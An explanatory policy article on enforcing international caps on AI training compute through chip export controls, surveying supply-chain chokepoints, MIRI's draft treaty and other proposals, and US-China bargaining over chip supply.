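# Enforcing AI compute limits through trade restrictions and control of the chip supply chain

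## What compute limits are, and what enforcing them through trade would mean

A compute limit is an agreed cap on the computing power, or compute, that a developer or country may use for artificial intelligence (AI). People who propose one mostly want to slow or halt the training of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, because they fear misuse, an arms race or the loss of human control. No international compute limit is in force.

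If some states agreed on a compute limit, they would have to deal with the states that refused to join. Very few firms can make the chips that frontier AI needs, and they are subject to the laws of a few governments, chiefly those of the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. These supplier states could refuse to sell chips, or the machines that make them, to any country outside the agreement. Each would enforce its own export laws at its own borders, without direction from an international agency. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, similarly restricts trade with countries that haven't joined. No one has tried to enforce an AI compute limit this way, so the evidence has to come from treaties like that one, research on sanctions, and chip export controls that governments adopted for other purposes.

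### Why chips, and not data or algorithms

Developers need data, algorithms and compute to train a model, along with people who know how to combine them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the case for governing compute. People can copy data, algorithms and trained models quickly without taking them from the original holder, but a chip is a physical object that sits in one place and draws power, and a seller can withhold it from a buyer.

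Sastry and colleagues break this advantage into four properties. Compute is detectable, since a frontier training run occupies thousands of chips in a data center with a large electricity supply. It is excludable, because an owner can keep others from using hardware, which nobody can do with a published algorithm. It is quantifiable, and its supply chain is highly concentrated. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by independent scientists from the UN Scientific Advisory Board, makes much the same case, but cautions on excludability that compute is contested because some countries already use export controls on this hardware. The brief also estimates that the compute used for frontier training has doubled roughly every six months over the past decade. If that pace continues, a state that loses access to new chips cannot keep up for long using the ones it already has.

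Chips are hard to count in practice. The research group Epoch AI estimates world sales from company accounts, analysts' figures and press reports. It converts them into "H100-equivalents" by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of the H100, an Nvidia chip that was the most common AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Most of the 90 percent confidence intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two, which is precise enough for following the industry but much too imprecise for a treaty that allots chips by country. Such a treaty would need sellers to report every chip, and Sastry and colleagues explore an international chip registry as one possible mechanism.

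A compute limit constrains only the largest AI projects, so it addresses only part of the problem. Some specialized models could do serious harm with little computing power, and better algorithms keep lowering the amount that a given capability requires.

### Three things a limit could cap

A limit on a training run caps the total arithmetic used to train one model, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers). *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which argues for a global "pause button" for AI training, gives 10^25 FLOP as a figure that regulatory proposals often use. A limit on a cluster caps how fast one linked set of chips can calculate. The paper's example is 10^20 FLOP per second, about what 100,000 H100 chips can do in theory. Both numbers have been used in domestic law to trigger duties rather than to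 prohibit anything. The European Union's AI Act puts extra obligations on models above 10^25 FLOP, and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, required owners to report clusters above 10^20 FLOP per second.

A ceiling on the national stock limits how many chips a country may hold, whoever owns them. The closest example is an American rule of January 2025 that would have let most countries import the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s each through 2027. The Trump administration dropped it that May, before companies had to comply. The United States wrote the rule alone, as a supplier, so it was an allowance for customers rather than an agreement with them.

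The choice of ceiling matters for enforcement through trade, as some rough arithmetic shows. If chips run at 40 percent of their rated speed during training, a fairly typical figure, a cluster at the ceiling of 10^20 FLOP per second finishes a run of 10^25 FLOP in about three days. A cluster a tenth of that size breaks no cluster rule and needs about a month. Even 1,500 H100s could finish the run in a little over six months, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, ten thousand times as many. No trade ban could keep a determined government from finding 1,500 chips. If the ceiling on training runs were 10^27 FLOP instead, reaching it in the same six months would take 150,000 chips, a quantity that suppliers and customs officers have some chance of noticing. Refusing to trade is therefore poorly suited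 to stopping small violations and more plausible against large ones, and it acts directly on a country's total stock of chips.

### How an AI chip is made, and who controls each step

Research firms publish quarterly market shares for two of the steps. For the second quarter of 2026, TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) covers foundries, the factories that make chips to other firms' designs, and Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) covers high-bandwidth memory. Public figures for the other steps are older or rougher.

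| Step | Leading firms and shares | Main authority |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, much the largest; Google, Amazon, AMD; Huawei | United States; China for Huawei |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA: about three quarters of sales in 2024 | United States |
| EUV machines | ASML, the only commercial supplier | Netherlands |
| Fabrication | TSMC 72.5%, Samsung 5.9%, SMIC 5.4% of foundry revenue | Taiwan; South Korea; China |
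| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% of revenue | South Korea; United States for Micron |
| Packaging | TSMC, with overflow to ASE and SPIL | Taiwan |
| Server assembly | Foxconn, about 40% of AI servers by its own account; Quanta, Wistron, Dell, Supermicro | Taiwan; United States; countries with the factories |

Chip production begins with a designer such as Nvidia, which decides what circuits a chip will have and owns no chip factory. Chips designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei provide the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI, and all of these companies but Huawei are American. A modern AI chip has tens of billions of transistors, too many for engineers to lay out by hand, so they use software that places the circuits, checks them for faults and produces the patterns for the factory. Siemens EDA, which makes such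 software, has a German parent but is headquartered in the United States.

A factory prints those patterns onto silicon wafers with light. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and every producer of leading-edge AI chips buys its EUV machines from the Dutch firm ASML. ASML assembles the vast majority of its lithography machines at Veldhoven and in most cases ships new ones to customers directly from the Netherlands, according to its *2025 Tax Report*. The Dutch government can therefore physically stop machines from leaving the country, in addition to having legal authority over the firm. It has restricted exports of certain advanced systems since 2023, according to Semicon Leaders Asia's *ASML Delivers Record 2025 Profit as AI Driven Chip Demand Accelerates*. ASML also makes some modules and measuring systems in the United States, Germany, South Korea, China and Taiwan,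 so the governments there can restrict the supply of those products too.

Fabrication repeats the cycle of coating, printing and etching hundreds of times over several months. The UN Scientific Advisory Board puts the Taiwanese firm TSMC's share of the most advanced AI chips at about 90 percent. This share matters most for a compute limit, because developers train frontier models on these chips. TSMC's 72.5 percent share is of all foundry revenue, which includes sales of simple chips for cars and televisions. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, expects TSMC's share to be 44 percent in 2026, in a wider market that also counts packaging houses and companies that manufacture their own designs.

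TrendForce also reports that AI orders have filled TSMC's 5/4-nanometer and 3-nanometer production lines. This shortage helps a supplier state because a refused customer has trouble finding another factory, while the factory that refuses can sell to the next firm in the queue. TSMC's technical lead is less secure than its lead in capacity. Intel and Samsung both brought chips from their newest, 2-nanometer processes to market in the first quarter of 2026, ahead of TSMC, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). That gives the US and South Korean governments more influence over fabrication but does not help an outsider.

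An AI processor spends much of its time waiting for data, so manufacturers place stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside it. The ranking of the three companies that make this memory is changing quickly. Kwon (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망*, reported an estimate by the investment bank Bernstein, based on Korean export statistics, that Samsung overtook SK hynix in the third quarter, with revenue of $8.7 billion against $7.6 billion. The order hardly matters for trade enforcement, because both firms are South Korean and the third, Micron, is American.

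Packaging joins the processor and its memory on a shared base. AI chips usually use TSMC's version, CoWoS, and Zeng reports that the company has raised its capacity to 125,000 wafers a month. SemiMedia reported that overflow orders go to ASE and SPIL, which are also Taiwanese. Assemblers then build the finished chips into servers with networking, power and cooling. This last step is the least concentrated, with factories in many countries.

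Most of the servers end up with a few American companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the compute that Epoch AI could trace at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The US government therefore has authority over much of the existing compute as well as over the supply of chips.

Four governments could together block nearly every step of the chip supply chain. Japan and Germany matter almost as much, since Japanese firms supply much of the light-sensitive coating for wafers and a German firm makes the mirrors in ASML's machines. The United States also claims legal authority over many foreign-made goods that depend on American software or equipment, which gives it influence over steps where it has no leading firm. Taiwan's government licenses its own exports, but it could not easily sign a treaty because most countries do not recognize Taiwan as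 a state.

The supply chain also gives more leverage over chipmaking than over finished chips. Making an advanced chip takes every step in the chain, so one supplier's refusal may be enough to stop a country from building its own industry. Keeping finished chips from an outsider requires every seller and reseller to cooperate, because anyone who already has chips can supply them. Chips go out of date in a few years, while a lithography machine can make new ones for much longer. These differences make a good case for stricter rules on the machines than on the chips.

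### The four tasks of enforcement

Controlling the chip supply does not settle who would run the system. Al Ramiah and colleagues divide the work into governance, enforcement and verification, and compare it with taxation, where a legislature writes the tax code, employers withhold tax from wages, and auditors check afterwards. For an agreement among states, it is useful to treat judging as a separate task. If an inspector finds 40,000 unregistered chips in a warehouse, somebody still has to decide whether their owner broke the rule. The four tasks are then setting the rule, detecting violations, judging them and imposing penalties. States can hand any of these to a central body or keep it for themselves.

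States would need to update a compute limit after signing the agreement, because algorithms improve and a threshold that prevents dangerous models this year may allow them in three years. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel revise the threshold regularly. They cite the AI Act, which lets the European Commission update its FLOP threshold without full parliamentary approval. Without such a panel, each supplier state would set the threshold in its own licensing rules and try to match the others. This would avoid creating a new institution, but the thresholds might diverge.

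Inspectors from an international agency can detect violations, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at civilian nuclear sites. National customs services, intelligence agencies and chip companies' sales departments can too. Some schemes would work at either the national or the international level. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes one in which a developer notifies its own government or an international body of a large training run, and the company renting out the chips checks for that notice before granting access.

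*Outcasting* (Hathaway and Shapiro, 2011) gives two examples that best show how trade law and general international law differ on who judges a breach. A member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) that thinks another has broken the trade rules must take its complaint to the Dispute Settlement Body and win before it may retaliate. General international law lets an injured state judge for itself. In 1978 France decided that an American airline had breached an air services agreement by moving its Paris passengers to a smaller plane in London, and turned one of the airline's flights back from Paris without letting anyone off. The United States thought France was in breach and ordered French airlines to file their schedules. The two governments sent the matter to arbitration only later.

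Punishing violators is the task that states most often keep for themselves rather than give to a central body. The WTO judges disputes but cannot punish anyone itself, so the winning complainant raises its own trade barriers. When the UN Security Council ordered sanctions on Libya in 1992, member states carried them out. The World Health Organization is one exception, because its assembly can suspend the vote of a member that does not pay its dues. Enforcement can therefore be centralized to different degrees. In the most decentralized compute limit, supplier states would agree on a number, use their own agencies to watch for violations, judge cases themselves and refuse export licenses.

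### Exclusion as a penalty

Hathaway and Shapiro argue that rules can be enforced without police, through what they call outcasting, which means denying the disobedient the benefits of social cooperation and membership. Medieval Iceland worked partly like this. Its assembly could declare a man an outlaw but had no officers to send after him, and his neighbors enforced the sentence, mainly by withdrawing the benefits of belonging to the community. Hathaway and Shapiro argue that most international law is enforced the same way, by states instead of neighbors. This is their reply to the common complaint that international law is not real law because it has no police force behind it.

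They sort such arrangements by five choices:

- whether states may exclude the offender or must;
- whether some authority has to rule first;
- whether the excluding states withhold the same kind of benefit that the offender denied to them;
- whether the penalty has to be proportionate;
- whether only injured states take part, or others too.

Most of these choices are easy to make for a compute limit. Retaliating in kind would be absurd because answering one forbidden training run with another adds to the danger. The penalty has to take away something else the offender wants, and chips are the obvious candidate. Refusing a sale costs the seller money, and Hathaway and Shapiro's remedy when exclusion is costly is to make it compulsory. States with no special injury would also have to take part, because a violation might harm anyone, while only a few states control the chokepoints.

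The hard choice is whether a tribunal must rule on a violation before states punish it. Hathaway and Shapiro expect adjudication almost whenever uninjured states take part in the punishment, because cooperation can unravel if each state punishes on its own judgment. Of the eight possible designs that include such states without adjudication, they found working examples of only one. That design is compulsory, takes away a different kind of benefit and keeps the penalty proportionate, which is very close to what a compute limit seems to need. They acknowledge that their survey was not exhaustive, but it suggests that a limit without a tribunal would be unusual, though not unprecedented.

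Outcasting fits states that violate a compute limit better than states that never joined it. A state that never joined has broken no rule, so refusing to trade with it is closer to reserving a club's facilities for members. Under the Montreal Protocol, parties must not trade the listed chemicals with non-parties, and a party that fails to comply can lose its trading rights. Hathaway and Shapiro see the two measures as connected, because the ban on trade with non-parties makes trade a privilege that the treaty can later withdraw. They also say that one limit of outcasting is its dependence on the benefits of cooperation. A country that can make its own chips, as China is trying to do, has less to lose from exclusion.

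*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) examines why a few states have so much to withhold. Farrell and Newman argue that many economic networks concentrate power, whereas liberal theorists of globalization had expected them to spread it and make countries depend on one another more or less equally. A newcomer tends to connect to whoever already has the most connections, services become more useful as more people use them, and well-connected firms learn faster than others. Over time, most traffic comes to run through a few hubs. Businesses build these hubs for efficiency, but the governments with authority over them can use them to coerce other countries.

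A state can use a hub against others in two ways. It can observe what passes through the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people can observe everyone else. It can also cut others off from the hub or penalize their use of it, which they call the chokepoint effect. To do either, a government needs legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions that allow it to give the necessary orders. In their case study of financial messaging, the system through which banks tell each other about payments, the United States and its allies could do both, so long as they agreed. In their case study of the internet, the United States could observe without its allies' consent, but it had no domestic institutions that would let it demand the exclusion of other states.

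Farrell and Newman studied money and information, and mentioned supply chains only as a likely further case. Chips seem to fit, though the reasons for concentration differ somewhat. Enormous factory costs and decades of accumulated skill matter more than network effects. A government could learn a good deal about who is building what from the sales records of Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. These companies' home states also have the necessary institutions, because their export licensing offices can legally refuse a sale. No single state has authority over every hub, so the supplier states can cut others off only as long as they agree, roughly as the United States and its allies could in financial messaging.

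The United States has used that power against China since 2022, and several allies have adopted their own controls. Space War reports the stated worry that advanced technology could strengthen China's military. Semicon Leaders Asia describes the Dutch restrictions as covering systems with sensitive military uses. These controls are meant to keep a rival behind, and they do not limit training runs in the United States or the Netherlands. Under a shared cap, the same licensing officers would refuse a buyer because its government had rejected a limit that also applied to the seller's country.

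## The view that supplier states can enforce limits by refusing to supply outsiders

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has drafted a full treaty for a cap of this kind. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. They fear that a superintelligence built with present methods would wipe out humanity, and they want the halt to last until someone can build one safely, which may take decades. They say governments lack the political will for this today, and they offer their fifteen articles as an example. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) still presented the articles as an example in May 2026.

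Readers who doubt the forecast can still learn from the plan because it describes in detail how a coalition might treat countries that stay out.

### Why some countries could stay out

If the few countries that can make AI chips agree on a compute limit and sell chips only to each other, most of the governments that refuse to sign will have no practical way to exceed it. A limit on carbon emissions, by contrast, depends heavily on how many countries accept it, because any country can burn coal.

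MIRI makes this argument in a companion post on artificial superintelligence (ASI), *Would ASI development in non-party states undermine a nonproliferation agreement?* (2025). A coalition of the United States, China and their close allies would control almost the whole chip supply chain, and MIRI thinks it would be virtually impossible for an outsider to produce state-of-the-art AI hardware. Outsiders would keep the chips they had already bought but could not replace them as they wore out. Members would hold their own chips in monitored buildings, so an outsider could not secretly rent them for a forbidden training run.

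The coalition would have to act against outsiders fairly soon. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not restrict anyone else, the next-closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

Under ordinary export controls, a customer denied new chips falls further behind every year because the supplier keeps advancing. Under a shared cap, the members stop advancing, so an outsider only has to reach a fixed level of capability, with no deadline. MIRI's argument therefore holds only if the outsider's chips wear out faster than better algorithms reduce the number of chips it needs.

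Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years. A December 2025 post by MIRI argued that the factor might be 60 for developers catching up with what others have achieved, which would shorten the time to a little over one year. The draft restricts research as well as chips because of this decline.

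*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) gives MIRI's claim some support, but only on hardware. It examines whether a coalition could stop new chips from reaching unmonitored users. The proposed system would track every AI chip from the factory to the data center, refuse nearly all transfers to outsiders, and halt production at any factory that inspectors could not monitor. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that this would be technically sufficient today. If it failed, the coalition could stop making AI chips altogether, since it would have only a handful of factories to close. They expect enforcement to fail first on existing chips whose locations are unknown. They did not assess legal, commercial or sovereignty problems, so theirs is an engineering judgment and does not show whether the policy would work. It is also a sympathetic one, since Koopmanschap co-wrote the "pause button"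 proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues.

### The limits in MIRI's draft

The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. It sets a lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP for further training of models that existed before the agreement, because developers have already released many powerful models and nobody can recall them. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, while smaller runs need no approval.

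These are strict limits. The main ceiling is 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the level at which the European Union's AI Act adds obligations. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above this ceiling. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art at the time, used about three times the ceiling. Scher and colleagues set the ceiling low because nobody knows how much computation produces a dangerous model, and because algorithms may improve despite the research restrictions.

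Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips would have to be in a facility that its government has declared and opened to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. That many chips can perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would take two years to reach 10^24. Members would have 120 days to find and register every larger cluster. Scher and colleagues expect this to be easy for clusters of 100,000 chips and possibly quite difficult for those below 100.

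Refusing to sell chips could not enforce such a low ceiling on outsiders, because a hundred H100s would reach it in about four months. Inspectors could look for small clusters inside the coalition, but a ban on sales could at best prevent much larger projects outside it.

The draft treats sales according to what the buyer could do with the goods:

- **AI chips sold to members** have a presumption of approval, and the coalition tracks them.
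- **Chipmaking equipment sold to members** has no such presumption. The coalition's governing council must approve each sale by consensus, after considering whether the buyer might divert the equipment or leave the agreement.
- **AI chips and chipmaking equipment sold to non-members** have a presumption of denial, which means that the coalition normally refuses.

Chipmaking equipment faces stricter rules than chips because it stays useful for much longer. Scher and colleagues worry especially about a government that joins, builds a chip industry with the coalition's help and then withdraws. A departing member would have to give a year's notice and, during that year, surrender or disable its large clusters and advanced chipmaking machines. The council could also cap the world's annual output of AI chips to keep members from stockpiling them before leaving.

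Members would need the coalition's authorization to sell outsiders any chip made with 28-nanometer or finer technology, including the processors in everyday phones and laptops. The draft sets no presumption for or against approving these sales. The coalition could therefore threaten to cut an outsider off from much more than AI chips, but doing so would cost the members' own companies far more than cutting off AI chips alone.

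### What outsiders could do, and MIRI's response

MIRI's companion post lists many ways in which non-parties could undermine the agreement:

- A non-party could build a superintelligence, or rush toward one before others can stop it. Members that doubted they could stop it might abandon the agreement and join the race.
- Its researchers could improve chips and algorithms until a dangerous model needs much less hardware.
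- It could train a model more capable than any available in member states, and running such a model could be dangerous even if nobody trained it further.
- AI researchers could move there. Few people can advance the frontier, so even a small number would help a great deal.
- A member could cheat by secretly moving its research there.
- Companies there could avoid the cost of complying and undercut companies in member states, which would then lobby their governments against joining.
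- Members would have to pay to monitor it. Small countries would feel this most, especially early on, when few members would share the work of watching many outsiders.

MIRI would prefer to turn outsiders into members, starting by offering them rewards. Members could use the coalition's supervised computing clusters for socially beneficial AI. Richer members would give poorer ones technical help and share their costs. The founding members would do much of the early monitoring, when it is most expensive, so that small countries could join later at lower cost. Members could also keep their own chips and run existing models under inspection. Scher and colleagues compare this to nuclear power, where a country without nuclear weapons can operate reactors if it admits international inspectors.

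The draft's rules on sales would still let a country that hasn't joined rent monitored chips in member countries over the internet for permitted work. Scher and colleagues suggest that members could forbid this "if need be". Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that only this draft considered restricting outsiders' access to cloud computing. The coalition would probably have to forbid such rentals, since a country that can rent the computing power it wants has little reason to join and accept inspectors.

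The first penalty in MIRI's account is a ban on importing AI services from non-parties. A company outside the agreement might sell access to a model that companies in member states are not allowed to match, and sell it cheaply because it pays for no inspections. An import ban would keep that company out of the American and Chinese markets. This would protect companies in member states and give them less reason to lobby against the agreement. The ban relies on access to members' customers rather than on their chip factories, so members could still use it if outsiders learned to make advanced chips.

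MIRI does not explain how members would enforce the ban, and the draft agreement mentions trade restrictions only in general terms. An online service does not pass through customs, so governments would have to block connections or payments. They would have more trouble blocking a model that anyone can download. The ban would also do little to deter a government that wants AI for its army or intelligence services, because it does not need foreign customers.

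Next, the coalition would deny outsiders chips, chipmaking equipment, raw materials and other inputs. MIRI expects that a country without a large stock of chips could not finish a frontier training run in a reasonable time, or run the best existing models at a competitive cost. MIRI calls it vital that every country that already has a large stock join. The coalition would first offer these countries economic benefits and technology, then turn to trade restrictions, sanctions and visa bans if necessary. MIRI's claim that partial membership can work therefore holds if many countries with few chips stay out, but perhaps not if one country with a great many does.

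Another set of rules would stop people in member states from helping with banned research anywhere. Members could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish it, or provide chips for it. If a company in one country hired someone in a second to operate chips in a third, Scher and colleagues would hold all three countries responsible. MIRI wants researchers to risk arrest if they move abroad to continue banned work, and it would pay former AI developers to do safer research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them. US export law is a partial precedent, because it can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner as an export.

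Rules about people cover less of the problem as AI does more of the research. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that it was not obvious existing models could do much to help create superintelligence. They warned that governments would need to control the use of models, as well as their training, once AI could automate a substantial part of AI development. Leading laboratories now give AI a growing share of their research, so an agreement negotiated today would probably need controls on use from the start.

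If sanctions and other peaceful pressure failed, the draft would allow members to sabotage, seize or, as a last resort, bomb the hardware.

MIRI offers North Korea and Iran as good examples of how other countries can respond to a state that pursues a forbidden technology. North Korea is an awkward choice because it left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the consequences did not stop it. A policy that slows most countries and fails with one may be a success by the usual standards of arms control, but it would fail by MIRI's own standard because MIRI believes that a single superintelligence could kill everyone.

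### Who makes the decisions

MIRI's plan relies on trade, but it would give many decisions to central bodies rather than individual governments. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the coalition. Below it, a technical body would maintain the limits, coordinate inspections and authorize chip sales. The body's director could change a threshold immediately in an urgent case, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Scher and colleagues say they centralize "only those few functions which must be centralized", but those functions include most of the rule-making.

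The technical body would collect declarations and coordinate inspections to detect violations. The United States and China would also run their own intelligence operations and receive everything the body learned.

The draft gives individual states a larger role in imposing penalties than in setting rules or judging violations. The council would be the main judge. A member accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, after which the accuser could take the matter to the council. If the council found a violation, it could order more monitoring or the surrender of hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend stronger measures. Individual states would impose the sanctions and carry out any attack. In an emergency, a state with credible evidence could act first, and the council would review its action later.

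The council can act only by consensus, so the United States or China could block a ruling against itself. The other would then have to decide alone whether to retaliate, much as the United States and France did in their 1978 airline dispute. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the arrangement to defensive alliances that former enemies formed against an urgent common threat, but the comparison holds only if both governments come to fear superintelligence more than they fear each other.

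Taiwan could not easily sign the agreement, so Scher and colleagues suggest the approach it already takes to nuclear weapons. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits international inspectors under an arrangement that also involves the United States.

### Other offers to states that join

In 2025, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, proposed limiting training to 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's figure. He would also limit how fast a finished model can run. The United States would begin by asking companies to pause any training above the ceiling, and might lift the pause if other countries refused to take similar steps. It would then negotiate an agreement with China and any other country with advanced chipmaking, under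 a new agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

States that joined could keep buying high-end chips and receive technical support in managing their AI systems, while members' export controls would restrict chip sales to everyone else. Aguirre also proposes that manufacturers build chips that stop working in large clusters unless a remote authority keeps renewing permission. This would address a basic weakness of export controls, which give a supplier little power over a chip after it is sold. It would not help with older chips that lack the necessary features.

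Trade restrictions could enforce Aguirre's ceiling much more easily than MIRI's, because an outsider would need far more chips to exceed it. But a higher ceiling also permits more dangerous models. Aguirre accepts that some powerful and dangerous systems could fall below the ceiling, and would rely on liability law and safety regulation to deal with them.

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) makes the most generous offer to countries that join. Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who previously worked at OpenAI, named the plan after President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech. Members would hold frontier AI systems to common safety standards, share the benefits of AI, and keep high-risk systems out of the hands of non-members, but the plan sets no ceiling on computing power. Poorer members might receive cheap access to frontier models, computing capacity to run them, help adapting them to local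 needs, training for local experts, or cash. O'Keefe wants the recipients to lead in deciding what would make membership attractive.

Such generosity is risky because a country could join, collect chips and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and then leave with both. O'Keefe therefore wants benefits that a departing member cannot take with it. Cheap access to a model hosted abroad qualifies because the host can end it at any time, but a shipment of chips does not. The safest benefits to share are also those that leave recipients most dependent, which may make them less attractive to the countries they are meant to win over.

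O'Keefe doubts that states would soon trust a global regulator with their AI industries. Under O'Keefe's plan, an international organization would publish standards and check compliance, while each government wrote and enforced its own laws. Members would also review one another, and a country that failed to comply would risk being expelled and losing access to frontier hardware and software. This plan leaves more rule-making to national governments than MIRI's. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would give an agency more control by making chip imports conditional on its certificate.

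These plans differ most in how they treat China. O'Keefe starts with the United States and its democratic allies, which together contribute more than 90 percent of the value of the chip supply chain. That coalition would be easier to assemble, but O'Keefe warns that it would be seriously weakened if China built an independent chip industry and remained outside. MIRI makes China a founder, and Aguirre also wants it in the first round of negotiations. With China inside, the remaining outsiders would have very little chance of making their own advanced chips. The case for enforcing limits by refusing to supply them is then strongest, but it assumes that the United States and China have already agreed to limit themselves.

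## The view that chip supply is a bargaining tool for reaching an agreement

A coalition that needs China as a member has to give China a reason to join. The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib want the United States to use chip supply to provide one. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), they argue that China will not accept a deal on pacing AI that leaves it permanently in second place. Pacing means slowing frontier development enough for safety work to keep up, without necessarily halting it. They say the United States must therefore be prepared to threaten to throttle trade to get a deal that binds both countries.

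The threat is meant to produce cooperation. Goldstein and Salib (2025) had already argued in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that international collaboration was the rational American response to China's advances in AI. A threat may still be necessary because a country that expects to catch up has little reason to stop while it is behind. Fair terms give China a reason to sign, and the threat means it would be worse off if it held out.

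Fair terms are hard to define. If both countries slowed to the same speed, the United States would keep whatever lead it had when they signed. Under a common ceiling, such as MIRI's cap on training runs, China could catch up and then stay level with the United States. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, alesziegler predicts either a continuing race or an equal ceiling for both countries, because neither will accept a subordinate position. If that is right, the United States would have to offer something closer to a common ceiling than to an equal slowdown.

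### How a threat differs from standing enforcement

The coalition that Scher and colleagues propose would deny chips to a country until it joined. That policy can work even if the country's government never changes its mind, because a government without enough chips cannot finish a large training run. A threat to withhold chips works only if it changes the government's mind, and it works best when nobody has to carry it out. The threat also has to end when the other side agrees. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in the 1960s that military threats have to come with an assurance of this, because otherwise the target gains nothing by giving in.

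To bargain with chip supply, a supplier also needs to have something left to withhold. The United States already keeps its best chips from China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that the most advanced chip China could buy under license was Nvidia's second-tier H200, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Washington can therefore threaten to cut off the H200 and the American computing power that Chinese firms rent abroad, or offer more of both.

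*Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), by the research firm Rhodium Group, gives a rough idea of how much this is worth by comparing two American policies. If Washington makes deals and lets Chinese firms rent computing power from large American cloud companies, the United States would have five times as much compute in 2030 as Chinese firms can use, or three times as much if China's own chip production grows well. If Washington instead revokes the H200 licenses and strictly enforces its controls on smuggling and rentals, the United States would have 17 times as much, or five times as much if China's chip production grows well.

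If total American compute is the same under both policies, the strict policy leaves Chinese firms with about 70 percent less compute than the lenient one when China's chip industry struggles, and about 40 percent less when it does well. Either would be a serious loss, but the threat of the strict policy weakens as Chinese factories improve, so it would be better to make it early.

### What China has to believe

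Suppose China can either limit the pace of its AI development or keep racing, and the United States can either supply chips or restrict their supply. The table gives invented scores for how much China would like each outcome.

| | United States supplies chips | United States throttles supply |
|---|---|---|
| **China keeps racing** | 6 | 2 |
| **China paces** | 4 | 0 |

If Chinese leaders believe that the United States will throttle their chip supply if they race and provide chips if they pace, they expect a payoff of 2 from racing and 4 from pacing, so they accept the deal. If they think the threat is a bluff, they expect 6 from racing and 4 from pacing, so they keep racing. If they believe the threat but expect the United States to go on throttling after they comply, they expect 2 from racing and 0 from pacing, so they also keep racing, but with fewer chips.

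Beijing's beliefs about how Washington will respond are matters of degree, so let *p* be the chance Beijing assigns to the United States throttling supply if China races, and *q* the chance it assigns to the United States supplying chips if China paces. Racing is then worth 2*p* + 6(1 − *p*), or 6 − 4*p*, and pacing is worth 4*q*. China accepts only if 4*q* is greater than 6 − 4*p*, so *p* + *q* must exceed 1.5. If Beijing puts both chances at 70 percent, the sum is 1.4 and there is no deal, even though Beijing thinks Washington will probably do what it says in both cases. At 80 percent each, there is a deal. With these scores, even if Beijing is certain that the United States would throttle supply in response to racing, it rejects the deal if it puts the chance of getting chips for pacing at 50 percent or less.

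The same numbers show why the terms of a deal matter. Suppose a deal that kept China in second place were worth only 1 to China, even with chips supplied. China would refuse that deal even if it trusted the United States completely, because racing with a restricted chip supply is still worth 2. This example illustrates Goldstein and Salib's first claim.

The United States would also have to be able to tell whether China was complying. If it could not, it might throttle an honest partner by mistake or on suspicion, and Beijing would have to allow for that when judging the promise. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes the science of verifying such commitments as nascent in Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*

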